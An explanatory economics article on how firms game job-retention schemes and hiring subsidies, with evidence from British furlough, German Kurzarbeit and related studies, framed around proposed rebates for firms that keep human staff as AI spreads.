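# Gaming employment-linked subsidies: evidence from job-retention schemes and what it implies for AI-era employment rebates

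## What are employment-linked subsidies, and when does gaming them pay?

An employment-linked subsidy is public money or tax relief that a firm receives on condition that it keeps, hires or pays workers. Governments use these subsidies to prevent layoffs in a recession, bring work to poor districts, help people employers tend to pass over, and win large plants from rival regions. The practice goes back at least to 1927, when Germany introduced Kurzarbeit, or short-time work, in which the firm cuts hours and the state replaces part of the pay for the hours not worked. Cahuc (2024), in *The Micro and Macro Economics of Short-Time Work*, counts 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, with such a scheme before the 2008–2009 recession, and 25 by 2009. At the peak of the Covid-19 recession, in May and June 2020, the French scheme covered up to 35% of the country's workers. The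 highest coverage rates in earlier recessions were closer to 5%.

Governments use employment-linked subsidies to save jobs that would otherwise disappear or to prompt hires that would otherwise not happen. Officials cannot directly observe whether a job or hire depended on the subsidy, so they base payments on things they can observe, such as names on a payroll, reported hours or headcount on 31 December. A firm that knows the rule may be able to meet it without saving or creating a job. The same problem applies to the human-employment rebate, a newer proposal to give payments or tax reductions to firms that keep employing people as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

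### What the money pays for

Short-time work and furlough are job-retention schemes, which are subsidies that aim to stop firms dismissing staff during a downturn. Both pay for hours not worked. Under furlough, the employee goes on leave but stays on the payroll, and the state pays most of the wage. Furlough schemes support only jobs that the firm has temporarily suspended, according to the OECD's *Job retention schemes during the COVID-19 crisis*. Under short-time work, the employee may still come in two days a week, for example, and the support is proportional to the cut in hours, as an interview in IAB-Forum's *International perspectives on applying short-time work during the Covid-19 crisis* (2023) explains. In both schemes the employment contract stays in force even if the employee does no work, which the OECD's *Riding the waves* calls crucial.

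Employers usually claim in arrears. According to Cahuc, the firm gets approval, cuts hours as needed, pays its staff from its own funds, and then reports the actual hours for reimbursement. The government therefore relies on the employer to report hours worked, and the employer gains by understating them.

Other governments paid firms to maintain their payrolls. These wage subsidies cover hours worked, though a firm can also use them to top up the earnings of staff on reduced hours. Australia, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands ran wage subsidies during the pandemic, and governments typically reserved them for firms whose revenue had fallen sharply.

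A hiring credit is a tax credit for taking on workers. Legislators often attach a baseline, a past level of employment or payroll to which they compare the firm's current level, because otherwise a firm would earn a credit every time it replaced a worker who left. Many credits cover only hires from a named group, such as the long-term unemployed, or from a named place. Sometimes a state or city signs a contract with a single company, which promises a number of jobs by a certain date in return for tax relief or cash. These contracts tend to include a threshold, a level at which the firm's entitlement jumps, and some include a clawback, a rule that makes the firm repay if it does not keep the promised jobs.

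| What the money pays for | Example | What the firm reports | What officials cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours not worked | German Kurzarbeit, British furlough | Normal hours and hours worked | Whether staff went on working |
| Payroll kept | Australia's JobKeeper, the American Employee Retention Credit | Wages, and often a fall in revenue | Whether the firm would have kept its staff anyway |
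| New hires | The American New Jobs Tax Credit of 1977 | Employment now and at the baseline | Whether the firm had already planned to grow |
| Hires from a group or place | The American Work Opportunity Tax Credit, empowerment zones | The worker's status or address | Whether the credit changed who got the job |
| A contracted number of jobs | Wisconsin's contract with the electronics maker Foxconn | Headcount on a date | Whether the people on the list have real work |

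### Fraud, avoidance and windfall

Money can go astray under any of these designs through fraud, through lawful avoidance or as windfall, and the remedies are quite different.

Fraud is a false claim. A print shop claims furlough pay for six employees and keeps all six at the presses.

In lawful avoidance, an employer reports truthfully but arranges its affairs to satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. For example, a café chain offered a credit for each new employee could split one 40-hour vacancy into two 20-hour jobs and collect the credit twice.

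Windfall, also called deadweight, is subsidy paid for a job or hire that would have existed without it. Suppose a law office decides in March to take on a receptionist, hears in April about a new hiring credit, and claims it. The office has done nothing wrong, but the treasury has spent money without changing what the office does.

An auditor can find fraud by comparing the claim with the facts. An audit of the café chain, however, would find every statement correct. Avoidance like this is more likely to show up in data on many firms, for instance as a suspicious number of companies just below a size limit. Nothing in the law office's files would reveal its windfall, so researchers need to compare claimants with similar firms that could not claim, which gives them some idea of what claimants would have done without the subsidy. An audit's error rate and a comparison study's windfall share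 therefore describe different money, and a low figure for one is no evidence that the other is low.

Some practices can be either legal avoidance or fraud. A nominal job exists on paper to satisfy a rule, with little or no real work. If the rule requires ten hours a week, giving someone a real ten-hour contract is avoidance, but recording those ten hours as forty is fraud. Reclassification means changing a worker's or firm's label, such as the contract type or the legal employer, to qualify for the subsidy without changing the work. It can also be legal or fraudulent, depending on whether the new label is accurate.

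### Which jobs a subsidy saves

Suppose that over a year a worker costs a firm *w* and yields output worth *v*, and that the government pays the firm *s* for the job. Without the subsidy the firm keeps the job if *v* is at least *w*. With the subsidy the firm keeps it if *v* + *s* is at least *w*. That leaves these cases:

- If *v* ≥ *w*, the firm would have kept the job anyway, and the subsidy is a windfall.
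- If *w* − *s* ≤ *v* < *w*, the subsidy saves the job.
- If *v* < *w* − *s*, the job goes anyway, and the government pays nothing for it.

If a worker costs $40,000 a year and the subsidy is $5,000, a job that yields $43,000 would survive without the subsidy, so the money is a windfall. A job that yields $37,000 loses the firm $3,000 a year without the subsidy and earns it $2,000 with it, so the subsidy saves the job. A job that yields $30,000 disappears either way. The value *v* should include whatever the firm would lose by letting the worker go. Cahuc's fuller model includes a dismissal cost and the expectation of better times, both of which make firms more willing to keep staff through a bad year.

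The government pays *s* for every job in the first two cases and gets something for its money only in the second. If a share *d* of the subsidised jobs is windfall, then out of every 100 subsidised jobs the subsidy has saved 100 × (1 − *d*), and the bill is 100 × *s*. Hence:

cost per job saved = *s* / (1 − *d*)

With a subsidy of $5,000 per job, each saved job costs $10,000 if the windfall share is 50%, $50,000 if it is 90%, and $100,000 if it is 95%. A study of ordinary size might not be able to statistically distinguish a 90% share from a 95% share, even though the cost per saved job doubles between them.

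Paying less per job barely lowers the cost of each job saved. Imagine a region with 900 jobs that are safe with or without the subsidy, where each extra $100 of subsidy per job saves two more. A subsidy of $5,000 per job saves 100 jobs and is paid on 1,000, which is the 90% case above, so each job saved costs $50,000. A subsidy of $2,500 saves 50 jobs and is paid on 950, so each job saved costs $47,500. In general, with *N* safe jobs, a subsidy of *s* dollars per job, and *g* jobs saved per dollar of *s*, the cost per job saved is *N*/*g* + *s*. Here *N*/*g* is $45,000, so the cost per job saved stays above that however small the subsidy is.

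To reduce the cost of a subsidy, legislators try to exclude safe jobs, those that would exist without it. They may require growth above a baseline, a fall in revenue, a cut in hours, or a worker from a group that rarely gets hired. Each condition also gives the firm something else to manipulate. It can let staff go before the baseline date, shift revenue from one quarter to the next, or look for a label that makes an ordinary recruit eligible. A subsidy open to everyone offers little to game but wastes money on safe jobs.

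Cost per job saved is also a gross figure, because it leaves out the unemployment benefit the treasury avoids paying and the tax it collects when a job is saved. Cahuc therefore treats net public cost as the right measure. If each saved job were worth $8,000 to the treasury (an invented number), the net cost would be $2,000 per job at a windfall share of 50% and $42,000 at 90%. Windfall money moves from taxpayers to the owners or staff of the firms that claim it, and how far that counts as a loss depends on how much weight one gives to their gains. The framework Cahuc uses, the marginal value of public funds, makes this weight explicit. It takes what everyone affected would be willing to pay for a policy, weights it by how much their welfare matters to society, and divides the total by the policy's net public cost.

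Paying for hours not worked also causes a loss that the simple algebra leaves out, because the payment itself reduces hours. In Cahuc's model an hour of work produces output *A*, the worker's dislike of working *h* hours is *h*²/2, and the state pays σ for each hour below the normal number *H*. When productivity is below *H*, the firm and worker maximise their joint gain by choosing *A* hours without the scheme and *A* − σ hours with it. Cahuc illustrates the model with *H* = 2 and σ = 0.5, in arbitrary units. With these values, a job with *A* = 1.8 survives without help, at 1.8 hours. Under the scheme its hours fall to 1.3 and the state pays 0.35, but the firm and worker together gain only 0.225. The other 0.125 is lost because the worker no longer does some work whose output is worth more than the effort.

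Cahuc uses the same model to derive a stronger result, that short-time work can save jobs only if some of the jobs in the scheme would have survived without it. Those jobs are productive enough to keep but not to run at normal hours. They are slightly more productive than the jobs the scheme saves, and their employers can claim the subsidy too. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, by Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, found both effects in French data from 2008–2009. The scheme saved jobs in firms that had suffered severe shocks, but it also paid substantial subsidies for jobs that would have survived anyway.

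There is still a good argument for requiring firms to cut hours. Cahuc summarises a model by Teichgräber and colleagues in which the government cannot tell which jobs are at risk. A firm with a full order book loses a lot by sending people home, so the requirement deters many firms that do not need help, which a general wage subsidy does not do. But the argument assumes that officials can verify hours, and Cahuc doubts that they can do so at reasonable cost, especially when firms report hours only afterwards. If an employer reports a cut that never took place, the scheme becomes a plain wage subsidy for that firm.

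### When a nominal job pays

So far *w* and *v* have been fixed facts about a job, and the firm's only choice has been whether to keep it. Gaming begins when the firm picks the contract to suit the rule. An employer who is after the subsidy alone will look for the cheapest contract that counts as a job. Call its yearly cost *k*, net of anything useful the person does. If officials detect the arrangement with probability *p* and the firm then loses an amount *P*, a nominal job pays when

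*s* > *k* + *pP*

A flat payment per head can easily meet this condition. Say the government pays $12,000 a year for each person employed, and a contract of 10 hours a week at $15 an hour counts. That contract costs $7,800 a year, so the firm clears $4,200 on each person it hires to do nothing, less a few hundred dollars of payroll tax. If the rules allow ten-hour contracts, the arrangement is lawful and *P* is zero. Now suppose the rules forbid jobs without real work, and a firm caught breaking them must repay the $12,000 and pay a fine of the same amount. The expected penalty then reaches $4,200 only if officials catch at least 17.5% of offenders. At a detection rate of 5%, the firm still makes $3,000 a head. Raising the minimum to 20 hours a week would help more, because the contract would then cost $15,600, which is more than the subsidy.

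A subsidy of 20% of wages, by contrast, shrinks along with the contract. On the same $7,800, the firm would receive $1,560 and lose $6,240. Changing the hours or pay wouldn't make the scheme profitable, because the firm would still collect only 20 cents for each dollar it spends. It can profit only if the wage is fictitious, in which case *k* is close to zero and the claim is fraud, or if the worker hands back more than 80 cents of every dollar, plus enough to cover the tax on the wage. Few strangers would agree to that, but a spouse or son on the payroll might, because the wage stays in the household.

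This protection depends on a low subsidy rate. If the state pays 80% of the wage, the firm comes out ahead once it recovers a little over 20 cents per dollar of wages, in cash or in useful work on the side. At 100%, an idle employee costs the firm nothing. Most OECD countries were roughly in that position at the start of the pandemic because, according to the OECD, they exempted firms from sharing the cost of hours not worked. A majority later required firms to contribute. A percentage subsidy also does nothing to reduce windfall payments, and it pays the most for the best-paid staff, whose jobs may have been the safest to begin with.

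Thresholds create much larger incentives to game a subsidy. Suppose a company receives $2 million if it has 500 employees on 31 December and nothing if it has 499. If it has 490, the ten extra hires it needs are worth $200,000 each, while keeping any one of its existing employees earns it no subsidy. Ten-hour contracts for December would cost about $650 each, so the company could get $2 million by spending $6,500. Even if the rules made it keep the new hires for a full year, it could hire as many as 256 of them and still make money, so companies far below the threshold also have a reason to game it.

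A headcount threshold can also make a percentage subsidy worth gaming. If a firm receives 20% of a $5 million payroll on condition that it keeps 100 employees, and it has slipped to 95, then adding five jobs that exist only on paper brings in $1 million. Other thresholds give better terms to firms below a certain size, so the employee who takes a firm over the limit costs it a large sum in lost subsidy. Such a firm may put its next recruits on another company's books, or split in two.

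### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had moved most reliably with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and they tended to break down worst for the measure a bank had targeted. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had estimated one of the failed relationships. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for control purposes. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line". The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on auditing in British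 universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point, arguably before Goodhart. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Both effects matter equally for employment subsidies. A per-head payment can make headcount a less reliable statistic, and it can also change how firms hire, as when the café chain splits a decent full-time post into two poor ones.

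Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons. In the regressional variant, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects its errors. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different aims acts on the measure.

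The adversarial variant fits a firm that reacts on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it further by whether the regulator pays the agent. If so, they call it a cobra effect, after a story (possibly a legend) that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their notation, the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus the regulator's metric. This closely fits a subsidised firm, which used to maximise profit and now maximises profit plus *s* times the number of eligible employees. The firm then finds something else that affects the metric, which the regulator had ignored because it never used to vary. Before the subsidy, hardly any firm paid people to do nothing, so headcount was a fair guide to the amount of work available. The subsidy gives firms a reason to write contracts without work, which makes headcount a poor guide.

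A windfall can occur without anyone changing their behavior. The law office with the new receptionist would have had the same headcount without the credit, so the measure was a poor guide to jobs created from the day the credit began. Of the variants, the regressional one fits this case best, if any does.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models agents who can alter, at a known cost, what a statistical model observes about them. The resulting bias depends on how steeply that cost rises. The cost *k* of a nominal job plays a similar role. The employment measure can remain reliable when a subsidy depends on it if *k* is high, but not if *k* is $650.

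Goodhart adds that authorities often want to show they have met the targets they set, so they may not intervene when they see the regulated party manipulating the result. A minister who has announced the number of jobs protected has little reason to ask how many of them involve any work.

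## Did firms on furlough and Kurzarbeit keep their staff working?

Many firms did keep their staff working, though the numbers depend a good deal on whom researchers asked and how. In April and May 2020, two thirds of British employees on furlough said in one survey that they had worked in the previous week, when the scheme was paying for them to stay at home. The following winter, roughly one in six German workers on Kurzarbeit reported working more hours than their employer had declared. British tax officials put the cost of furlough claims for people who were in fact working at £2.3 billion, a little over 3% of what the scheme paid out. All these figures rest on surveys, because officials had almost no other way to find out how much people were working.

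### What each scheme allowed

The British government announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, commonly called furlough, on 20 March 2020. An employer could send staff home for at least three weeks and claim 80% of their wages, up to £2,500 a month each, but they could do no work for the firm during that time. So a firm could rotate people back in for one week out of four, but not for two days a week. Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues (2020), in *Furloughing*, contrast this with the Italian, French and German schemes, which let firms cut hours as far as they needed.

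From 1 July 2020 British employers could bring furloughed staff back part-time, pay them for the hours they worked and claim for the rest. The government cut its share of wages to 70% in September and 60% in October, returned it to 80% when a new lockdown began in November, and cut it again in July and August 2021 before closing the scheme at the end of September. By then the scheme had paid £68.9 billion to 1.3 million employers for 11.7 million jobs, or about £5,900 a job, according to *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the British Parliament.

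Employers did not have to show that they had lost any business. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that ran the scheme, had 72 hours to check each claim, because ministers wanted claims paid within six days. It could look for signs of organised crime, such as many claims from one device. At first it also accepted only firms and employees already in its tax records. But it could not tell whether furloughed employees were still working.

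To claim Kurzarbeit, German firms had to show a loss of work. *Free riding on short-time work allowances?* (Bossler, Osiander and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules in force before the pandemic. At least a third of a firm's employees had to lose more than 10% of their gross monthly pay. The loss of work had to be temporary, unavoidable and economic in origin. Losses caused by bad management or ordinary seasonal dips did not qualify, and the firm first had to use up any slack in overtime and working-time accounts. The allowance replaced 60% of a worker's lost net pay, or 67% for a worker with a child, for up to 12 months. Workers already under notice could not receive it.

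In March 2020 the German government loosened most of these rules. Only 10% of a firm's employees now had to lose pay for it to qualify, temporary agency workers became eligible, and the maximum duration eventually rose to 28 months. For people who had lost at least half their hours, the allowance rose in steps to 80% (87% with a child) from the seventh month. The unemployment insurance system also reimbursed the employer's social security contributions, which firms had previously paid themselves for workers on short time. Once the reimbursement covered these in full, a firm could keep an idle employee at no cost unless it had agreed to top up the allowance.

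German firms file for Kurzarbeit in two stages. A firm first notifies the local employment agency that it expects to lose work. Kagerl (2024), in *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work*, notes that the firm has good reason to list its entire workforce at this point as a precaution. This is legitimate. The firm then claims in arrears each month, on a second form that lists the hours each employee actually lost. The payments are provisional until a review at the end of the spell.

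The form misuse takes therefore depends on the rules. Under Britain's first furlough rules, a single hour of work made the claim invalid, so the breach was easy to define and very easy to commit. Under Kurzarbeit, an employee could legitimately work three days a week, and the fraud would be working a fourth day while the firm claimed for it. That is harder for an inspector to spot, because finding someone at work doesn't prove a breach, but it also costs the state less per person. Britain began allowing furloughed staff to work part-time in July 2020.

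### Who worked on furlough in Britain

Adams-Prassl and her co-authors surveyed 4,931 people online on 9–11 April 2020 and another 4,009 on 20–21 May. A survey company drew both samples from its own panel to match the population's regional distribution. For the furlough questions, the team kept only people who had been employees in February. About 35% of them were on furlough, close to the 34% implied by official claims, which is some reassurance that the panel was not unusual.

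Adams-Prassl and colleagues asked all respondents about furlough and compared their hours in the previous week with their typical hours in February. Two thirds of furloughed employees with a single job had done some work, although the state was paying them not to. Including those who had done none, the mean was 15 hours and the median 10. Average hours were 44% lower than in February, so these employees were still working more than half their normal hours on average. Other British surveys at the time could not detect this because they asked about furlough only if respondents had reported working no hours.

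Some of this work could have been legal, since firms could rotate staff. The researchers asked about rotation in the April survey, and after they excluded everyone whose employer was formally rotating them, more than 60% of the rest still reported working. A few respondents may have gone on furlough only days before the survey and reported hours from before their furlough began, but the researchers doubt that this applies to many.

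Only 19% said that their employer had explicitly asked them to work. The gap between 19% and two thirds affects how the problem should be described. An employer who tells furloughed staff to carry on working and then claims 80% of their wages is committing fraud. An employee who answers customers' emails out of habit or fear for their job also puts the firm in breach of the rules, and the treasury loses the same money, but the firm may not have planned it or even know about it.

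The furloughed employees who kept working were mostly those whose jobs allowed it. In computer and mathematical occupations, 44% of furloughed employees said their employer had asked them to work, compared with 3% in transport. Among those who could do at least half of their job from home, only 17% did no work, and hours fell by a quarter. Men worked more than women while on furlough, younger people more than older people, and higher earners more than lower earners. Women were about 19 percentage points less likely than men to report any work, and about 10 points less likely once the researchers controlled for occupation, industry and contract type. Mothers were also more likely than fathers to have asked for furlough.

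Adams-Prassl and colleagues think the ban was a mistake, not that the government should have policed it harder. Part-time work keeps essential operations going and stops skills from fading, and they judge that the firms that broke the rule have "likely been welfare-improving". They add that the ban may have held back home working, because a firm has little reason to invest in it if its staff are not allowed to work. The argument has some force. In April 2020 a firm that obeyed the ban received £1,600 a month for a £2,000 employee who produced nothing, while a firm that broke it received the same money and got some useful work done. But this supports part-time furlough, in which the state pays only for the missing hours, and does not justify paying for hours that someone worked. The researchers also concede that the firms that obeyed the rule lost out to those that did not.

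### How HMRC arrived at £2.3 billion

HMRC usually measures error and fraud by opening enquiries into a random sample of claims, but it knew in advance that this would not work for furlough. The payroll records a caseworker reviews look the same whether furloughed staff worked or stayed at home. Employees could say whether they had worked, but they could also refuse an interview, and some were colluding with their managers while others were afraid of them. HMRC ruled out visits to employers during lockdowns and judged that later visits would not be worth the cost.

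HMRC's own staff concluded that a representative survey of employees would provide the best evidence. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC never commissioned one for the period after June 2020 because it thought furloughed workers would be hard to sample and many would misunderstand their status once part-time furlough began. It built an estimate from existing surveys instead.

Six surveys covered March to June 2020. In five of them, between 9% and 26% of furloughed employees were working. In the sixth, 63% were, similar to what Adams-Prassl and colleagues had found. HMRC started from 20%, then excluded people who were volunteering, training or working in a second job, all of which the rules allowed, and made some further adjustments. It estimated that 6.6% of all spending in those months was for people who were working for the employer that claimed for them.

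HMRC had no surveys for the remaining 15 months, so it scaled the first figure down. It assumed that the overpayment per offending employee would be about four-fifths lower, because under part-time furlough only the part of the claim covering hours worked was invalid. It also assumed that about a fifth fewer employees would be involved. Multiplying 6.6% by 0.2 and 0.8 gives roughly 1.1%, the rate HMRC used.

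The assumption about overpayments follows from the rule change, although HMRC had two ways of calculating the reduction and chose the one that gave the lower estimate of fraud. The other assumption has little support. Caseworkers told the auditors that part-time furlough made it harder to tell whether someone was working during hours the state was paying for, so the number of offenders might as easily have risen.

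The choice of 20% matters more. With the rest of the model unchanged, starting from 9% would give about £1 billion, 26% about £3 billion and 63% over £7 billion. Question wording can shift the starting figure a long way within that range, since "did you do any work last week" counts someone who answered two emails and "did your employer ask you to work" does not. Those emails did count as work under the spring 2020 rules, but it is hard to believe that Parliament would have wanted the full grant back because of them.

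| Step in HMRC's estimate | March–June 2020 | July 2020–September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on staff working | Six surveys, from 9% to 63% | None |
| Share of furloughed staff working | 20%, before adjustments | About a fifth lower |
| Effect of working on the claim | Whole claim invalid | Only the hours worked invalid |
| Share of spending wrongly claimed | 6.6% | 1.1% |

The £2.3 billion is about two-thirds of all the error and fraud that HMRC estimated for furlough. People often confuse it with larger totals. Adding the other furlough losses and those from the parallel scheme for the self-employed gives £4.5 billion (range £3.2 billion to £6.3 billion). The £10.9 billion that the government's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner reported in December 2025 covers fraud and error in all the pandemic support schemes, including loans to businesses, not just furloughed staff who kept working.

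HMRC got very little of the £2.3 billion back. By March 2022 the team pursuing this kind of claim had closed 254 cases and identified about £640,000, roughly 0.03% of the estimated loss. HMRC also wrote to 88% of the largest businesses that had claimed, and they returned £370 million, though this covered mistakes of every kind. The public sent the fraud hotline 40,983 allegations about furlough and the scheme for the self-employed, and HMRC thought about half of them were worth looking into.

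Firms that HMRC caught rarely paid more than they owed. The law allowed penalties of up to 100% of an overpayment, but only where HMRC could show deliberate fraud. The government had chosen not to seek the power to penalise careless claimants, which HMRC has for ordinary taxes. By March 2022 HMRC had levied £1.1 million in furlough penalties, or 0.5% of the overpayments it had identified through compliance work.

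If the only sanction is repayment, the penalty *P* in the previous section's inequality equals the subsidy *s*, and a false claim is profitable when *s*(1 − *p*) > *k*. For an employee who would have been at work anyway, *k* is close to zero, so a false claim is profitable at almost any detection rate below 100%. A firm claiming £1,600 a month with a 5% chance of discovery expects to keep £1,520 of it. This calculation leaves out the risk of prosecution. By March 2022 HMRC had 24 criminal investigations open across furlough and the self-employed scheme, none of which had reached court. Firms that didn't make false claims must have been held back mostly by honesty, or by the worry that an employee would report them. HMRC gave them more reason to worry in early 2021, when it began telling employees about claims made in their names.

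A separate loss came from windfall payments to firms that would have kept their staff anyway. In a survey of employers, 15% of those that had claimed furlough money said that their sales had held steady or risen up to the end of October 2020. Most of these said they would still have closed or made people redundant without the scheme. Those that said they would not had claimed for around 354,000 jobs, 3.7% of all the jobs in the scheme until then, which would come to £1.5 billion if those jobs were typical. This narrow count leaves out firms whose sales fell but which would have kept their staff anyway, and it relies on employers to admit that they did not need the money.

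### Asking German workers a question they need not answer

German newspapers reported abuse of Kurzarbeit from the first weeks of the pandemic. The magazine *Focus* wrote that officials had suspected fraud in 1.4% of firms' registrations during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and that experts thought the true share could be 12 times as high, or about 17%. The German government has said it has no statistics on such cases that it could publish, so Bossler and his co-authors, most of them at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the federal employment agency, asked workers instead.

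They asked people who had been on Kurzarbeit during the pandemic whether they had worked more hours than their employer reported, whether they had been on the scheme although their workload and tasks were unchanged, and whether they had been on it after hearing that they would lose their job. About 1,100 people answered in each of two waves, the first starting in November and December 2020 and the second two months later.

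Workers may not want to admit any of this, since it implicates their employer and perhaps themselves. So the researchers gave a random half of the sample the questions in a disguised form, the crosswise model. Each respondent sees a sensitive question paired with a harmless one whose answers have a known distribution, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. The respondent says only whether the two answers are the same (both yes or both no) or different, so nobody can tell from the response whether the answer to the sensitive question was yes or no.

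Take 600 workers, of whom 120, or 20%, really did work more than their employer declared. About one mother in six was born in January or February. Among the 120, then, 20 have a yes to both questions and answer "the same". Among the other 480, the 400 whose mothers were born later in the year have a no to both, and they also answer "the same". The researchers see 420 such answers out of 600, or 70%. They know that *p*, the share of yes answers to the harmless question, is 1/6. Writing λ for the share who answer "the same" and π for the share they want to find,

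λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π), so π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

Setting λ = 0.70 and *p* = 1/6 gives π = 0.20, as it should. If nobody had worked extra hours, 500 of the 600 would have answered "the same", and the 20% estimate comes from the shortfall from 500 to 420. The disguise makes the estimate less precise. In this example the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, against 1.6 for a direct question to the same number of people.

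| What workers reported | Direct, first wave | Crosswise, first wave | Direct, second wave | Crosswise, second wave | All answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked more hours than declared | 15.4% | 22.1% | 14.3% | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| Unchanged workload | 36.8% | 38.2% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| Already told of dismissal | 2.0% | 10.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Bossler and colleagues treat the direct answers as a lower bound, because people under-report embarrassing things, and the crosswise answers as an upper bound. Some respondents do not trust or follow the crosswise method and tick a box at random, which pulls the estimate towards 50% and inflates rare behaviour the most. If 17% of respondents in the first wave had ticked at random and everyone else had told the truth in both formats, direct results of 15.4%, 36.8% and 2.0% would have produced crosswise results of about 21%,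 39% and 10%. The actual crosswise results were 22.1%, 38.2% and 10.3%. This close match suggests that the direct answers may be nearer the truth than the midpoint between the two sets of results. However, the pattern does not repeat in the second wave, where the dismissal figures in the two formats nearly agree.

Bossler and colleagues defend the crosswise answers by pointing out that workers who were less satisfied with their jobs reported more misuse, but only in that format. If these workers had been trying to make their employer look bad, the link should have been at least as strong in the direct answers, so the researchers infer that they were telling the truth once they felt safe. Another possible explanation is that unhappy people fill in surveys more carelessly. The link with dissatisfaction is strongest for the question about dismissals, the rarest of the three events, where careless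 answers would distort the estimate most.

Even so, the figure for extra hours stays between 14% and 22% in every cell of the table. Its meaning is less certain, because a worker might not know what the firm eventually reported. The firm settles its claim afterwards, so the worker may be comparing the hours with an earlier announcement. Bossler and colleagues had no employer records to check the answers against.

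Of workers on Kurzarbeit, 38.3% reported an unchanged workload and 17.6% worked more than their declared hours, so at least 20% must have had an unchanged workload without doing so. Some of them presumably did the same work in less time. Their firms had declared their hours truthfully, but the allowance requires a significant loss of work, and these employees had none. People on Kurzarbeit for only a small part of their week reported an unchanged workload more often than those on it for most of the week. This is consistent with firms trimming everyone's week by a few hours and expecting the same output, so that the state pays part of the wage bill and the staff work harder to make up for the lost hours.

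The dismissal question concerns firms that continue to claim for employees after telling them they will be dismissed. These employees are no longer eligible, so the firm shifts its wage costs during the notice period onto the insurance fund. The true share could be close to zero, since the crosswise estimate in the second wave was 2.2% with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points.

The team also estimated that, across the whole workforce, 7.5 million people had been on Kurzarbeit at some point in the pandemic up to late 2020. It estimated that about 1 million of them had worked more than declared and that 2.5 million had kept the same workload. These estimates use survey weights to correct for the kinds of people who did not respond, and they imply shares of about 13.5% and 33%, rather lower than the headline figures. Only about 5% of the people the institute contacted joined the panel.

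A later summary from the same institute, *Survey during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bossler, Fitzenberger and colleagues, 2024), reports 21% for extra hours and 39% for an unchanged workload over the same period, November 2020 to February 2021. Its abstract does not explain why these differ from the earlier 17.6% and 38.3%. Both later figures fall within the range that the journal article reports across its waves and question formats, and the 21% is close to the result from the crosswise questions alone, so the difference between the two publications is not evidence that misuse grew.

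Bossler and colleagues could not estimate the amount of money involved. Their German figure of 17.6% counts workers, so someone who worked one extra hour a month counts the same as someone who worked forty. Comparing it with the British figures of 6.6% or 1.1%, which are shares of spending, can't show that German firms cheated more. The closest British counterpart is the 20% that HMRC started from.

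### How many jobs did the money save?

If a fifth of the people in a scheme were working when they should not have been, it is fair to ask whether the scheme did any good. British unemployment figures are weak evidence on this. Unemployment peaked at 5.2%, well below the 10% that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expected in July 2020. But that forecast already assumed that furlough would run until the end of October, so the gap reflects the later extension and everything the forecasters got wrong about the pandemic.

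Researchers learn more by comparing firms that received short-time work subsidies with firms that applied and were refused. Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021) did this for the period after the financial crisis in Switzerland, where cantons approve or reject each application. Establishments that received the subsidy kept more of their staff, and Kopp and Siegenthaler concluded that it had prevented dismissals rather than merely delayed them. The comparison is reliable only if the cantons did not reject hopeless cases, or healthy ones, more often than the rest.

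In Italy, Giupponi and Landais (2023) used eligibility rules that admitted some firms and excluded others for reasons largely unrelated to how badly the crisis had hit them. They too found sizeable effects on employment, but the gains disappeared soon after the subsidy ended. They warn that in a long slump the scheme keeps workers from moving to better firms. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, whose French results came up in the previous section, used the fact that some regional offices approved more applications than others. Kagerl describes all three studies as attempts to get around the problem that firms choose whether to apply.

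Kagerl's own study covers German establishments in the pandemic, when too few applications were rejected to provide a comparison group. He instead matched each establishment that used Kurzarbeit with one that did not but was similar in industry, size, productivity and other respects, and followed both over time. Those on Kurzarbeit had 3–4% more employees than their matches in the year they used it. The difference vanished soon after they left the scheme, because staff who had stayed during the crisis then left in larger numbers, more of them by choice than by dismissal. Matching cannot fully account for how hard the pandemic hit each establishment. Those that used Kurzarbeit were probably hit harder than their matches, which would make the estimated effect too small.

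From these estimates Kagerl calculates that Kurzarbeit saved up to 500,000 jobs in 2020, or at most about one in 17 or 18 of the 8.75 million it supported. Many people were only partly on short time, so the support was equivalent to about 3.7 million full jobs, and on that basis the ratio is about one in seven. Kagerl stresses that the calculation is rough and ignores effects on the rest of the economy, such as the spending of people who kept their wages. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2021), a foundation close to the German trade unions, published a macroeconomic estimate more than four times as high, at about 2.2 million jobs secured in the pandemic, compared with some 330,000 in the financial crisis.

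Older estimates of windfall are lower than Kagerl's figures imply. Bossler and colleagues cite Hijzen and Venn (2011), who compared countries before and during the financial crisis and found that windfall took over one third of the subsidy, and Boeri and Bruecker (2011), who put it at up to 80%. By the previous section's formula, a saved job cost one and a half times the subsidy if windfall was one third, and five times if it was 80%. Kagerl's figures imply about 7 or about 17 times, depending on how one counts the jobs in the scheme.

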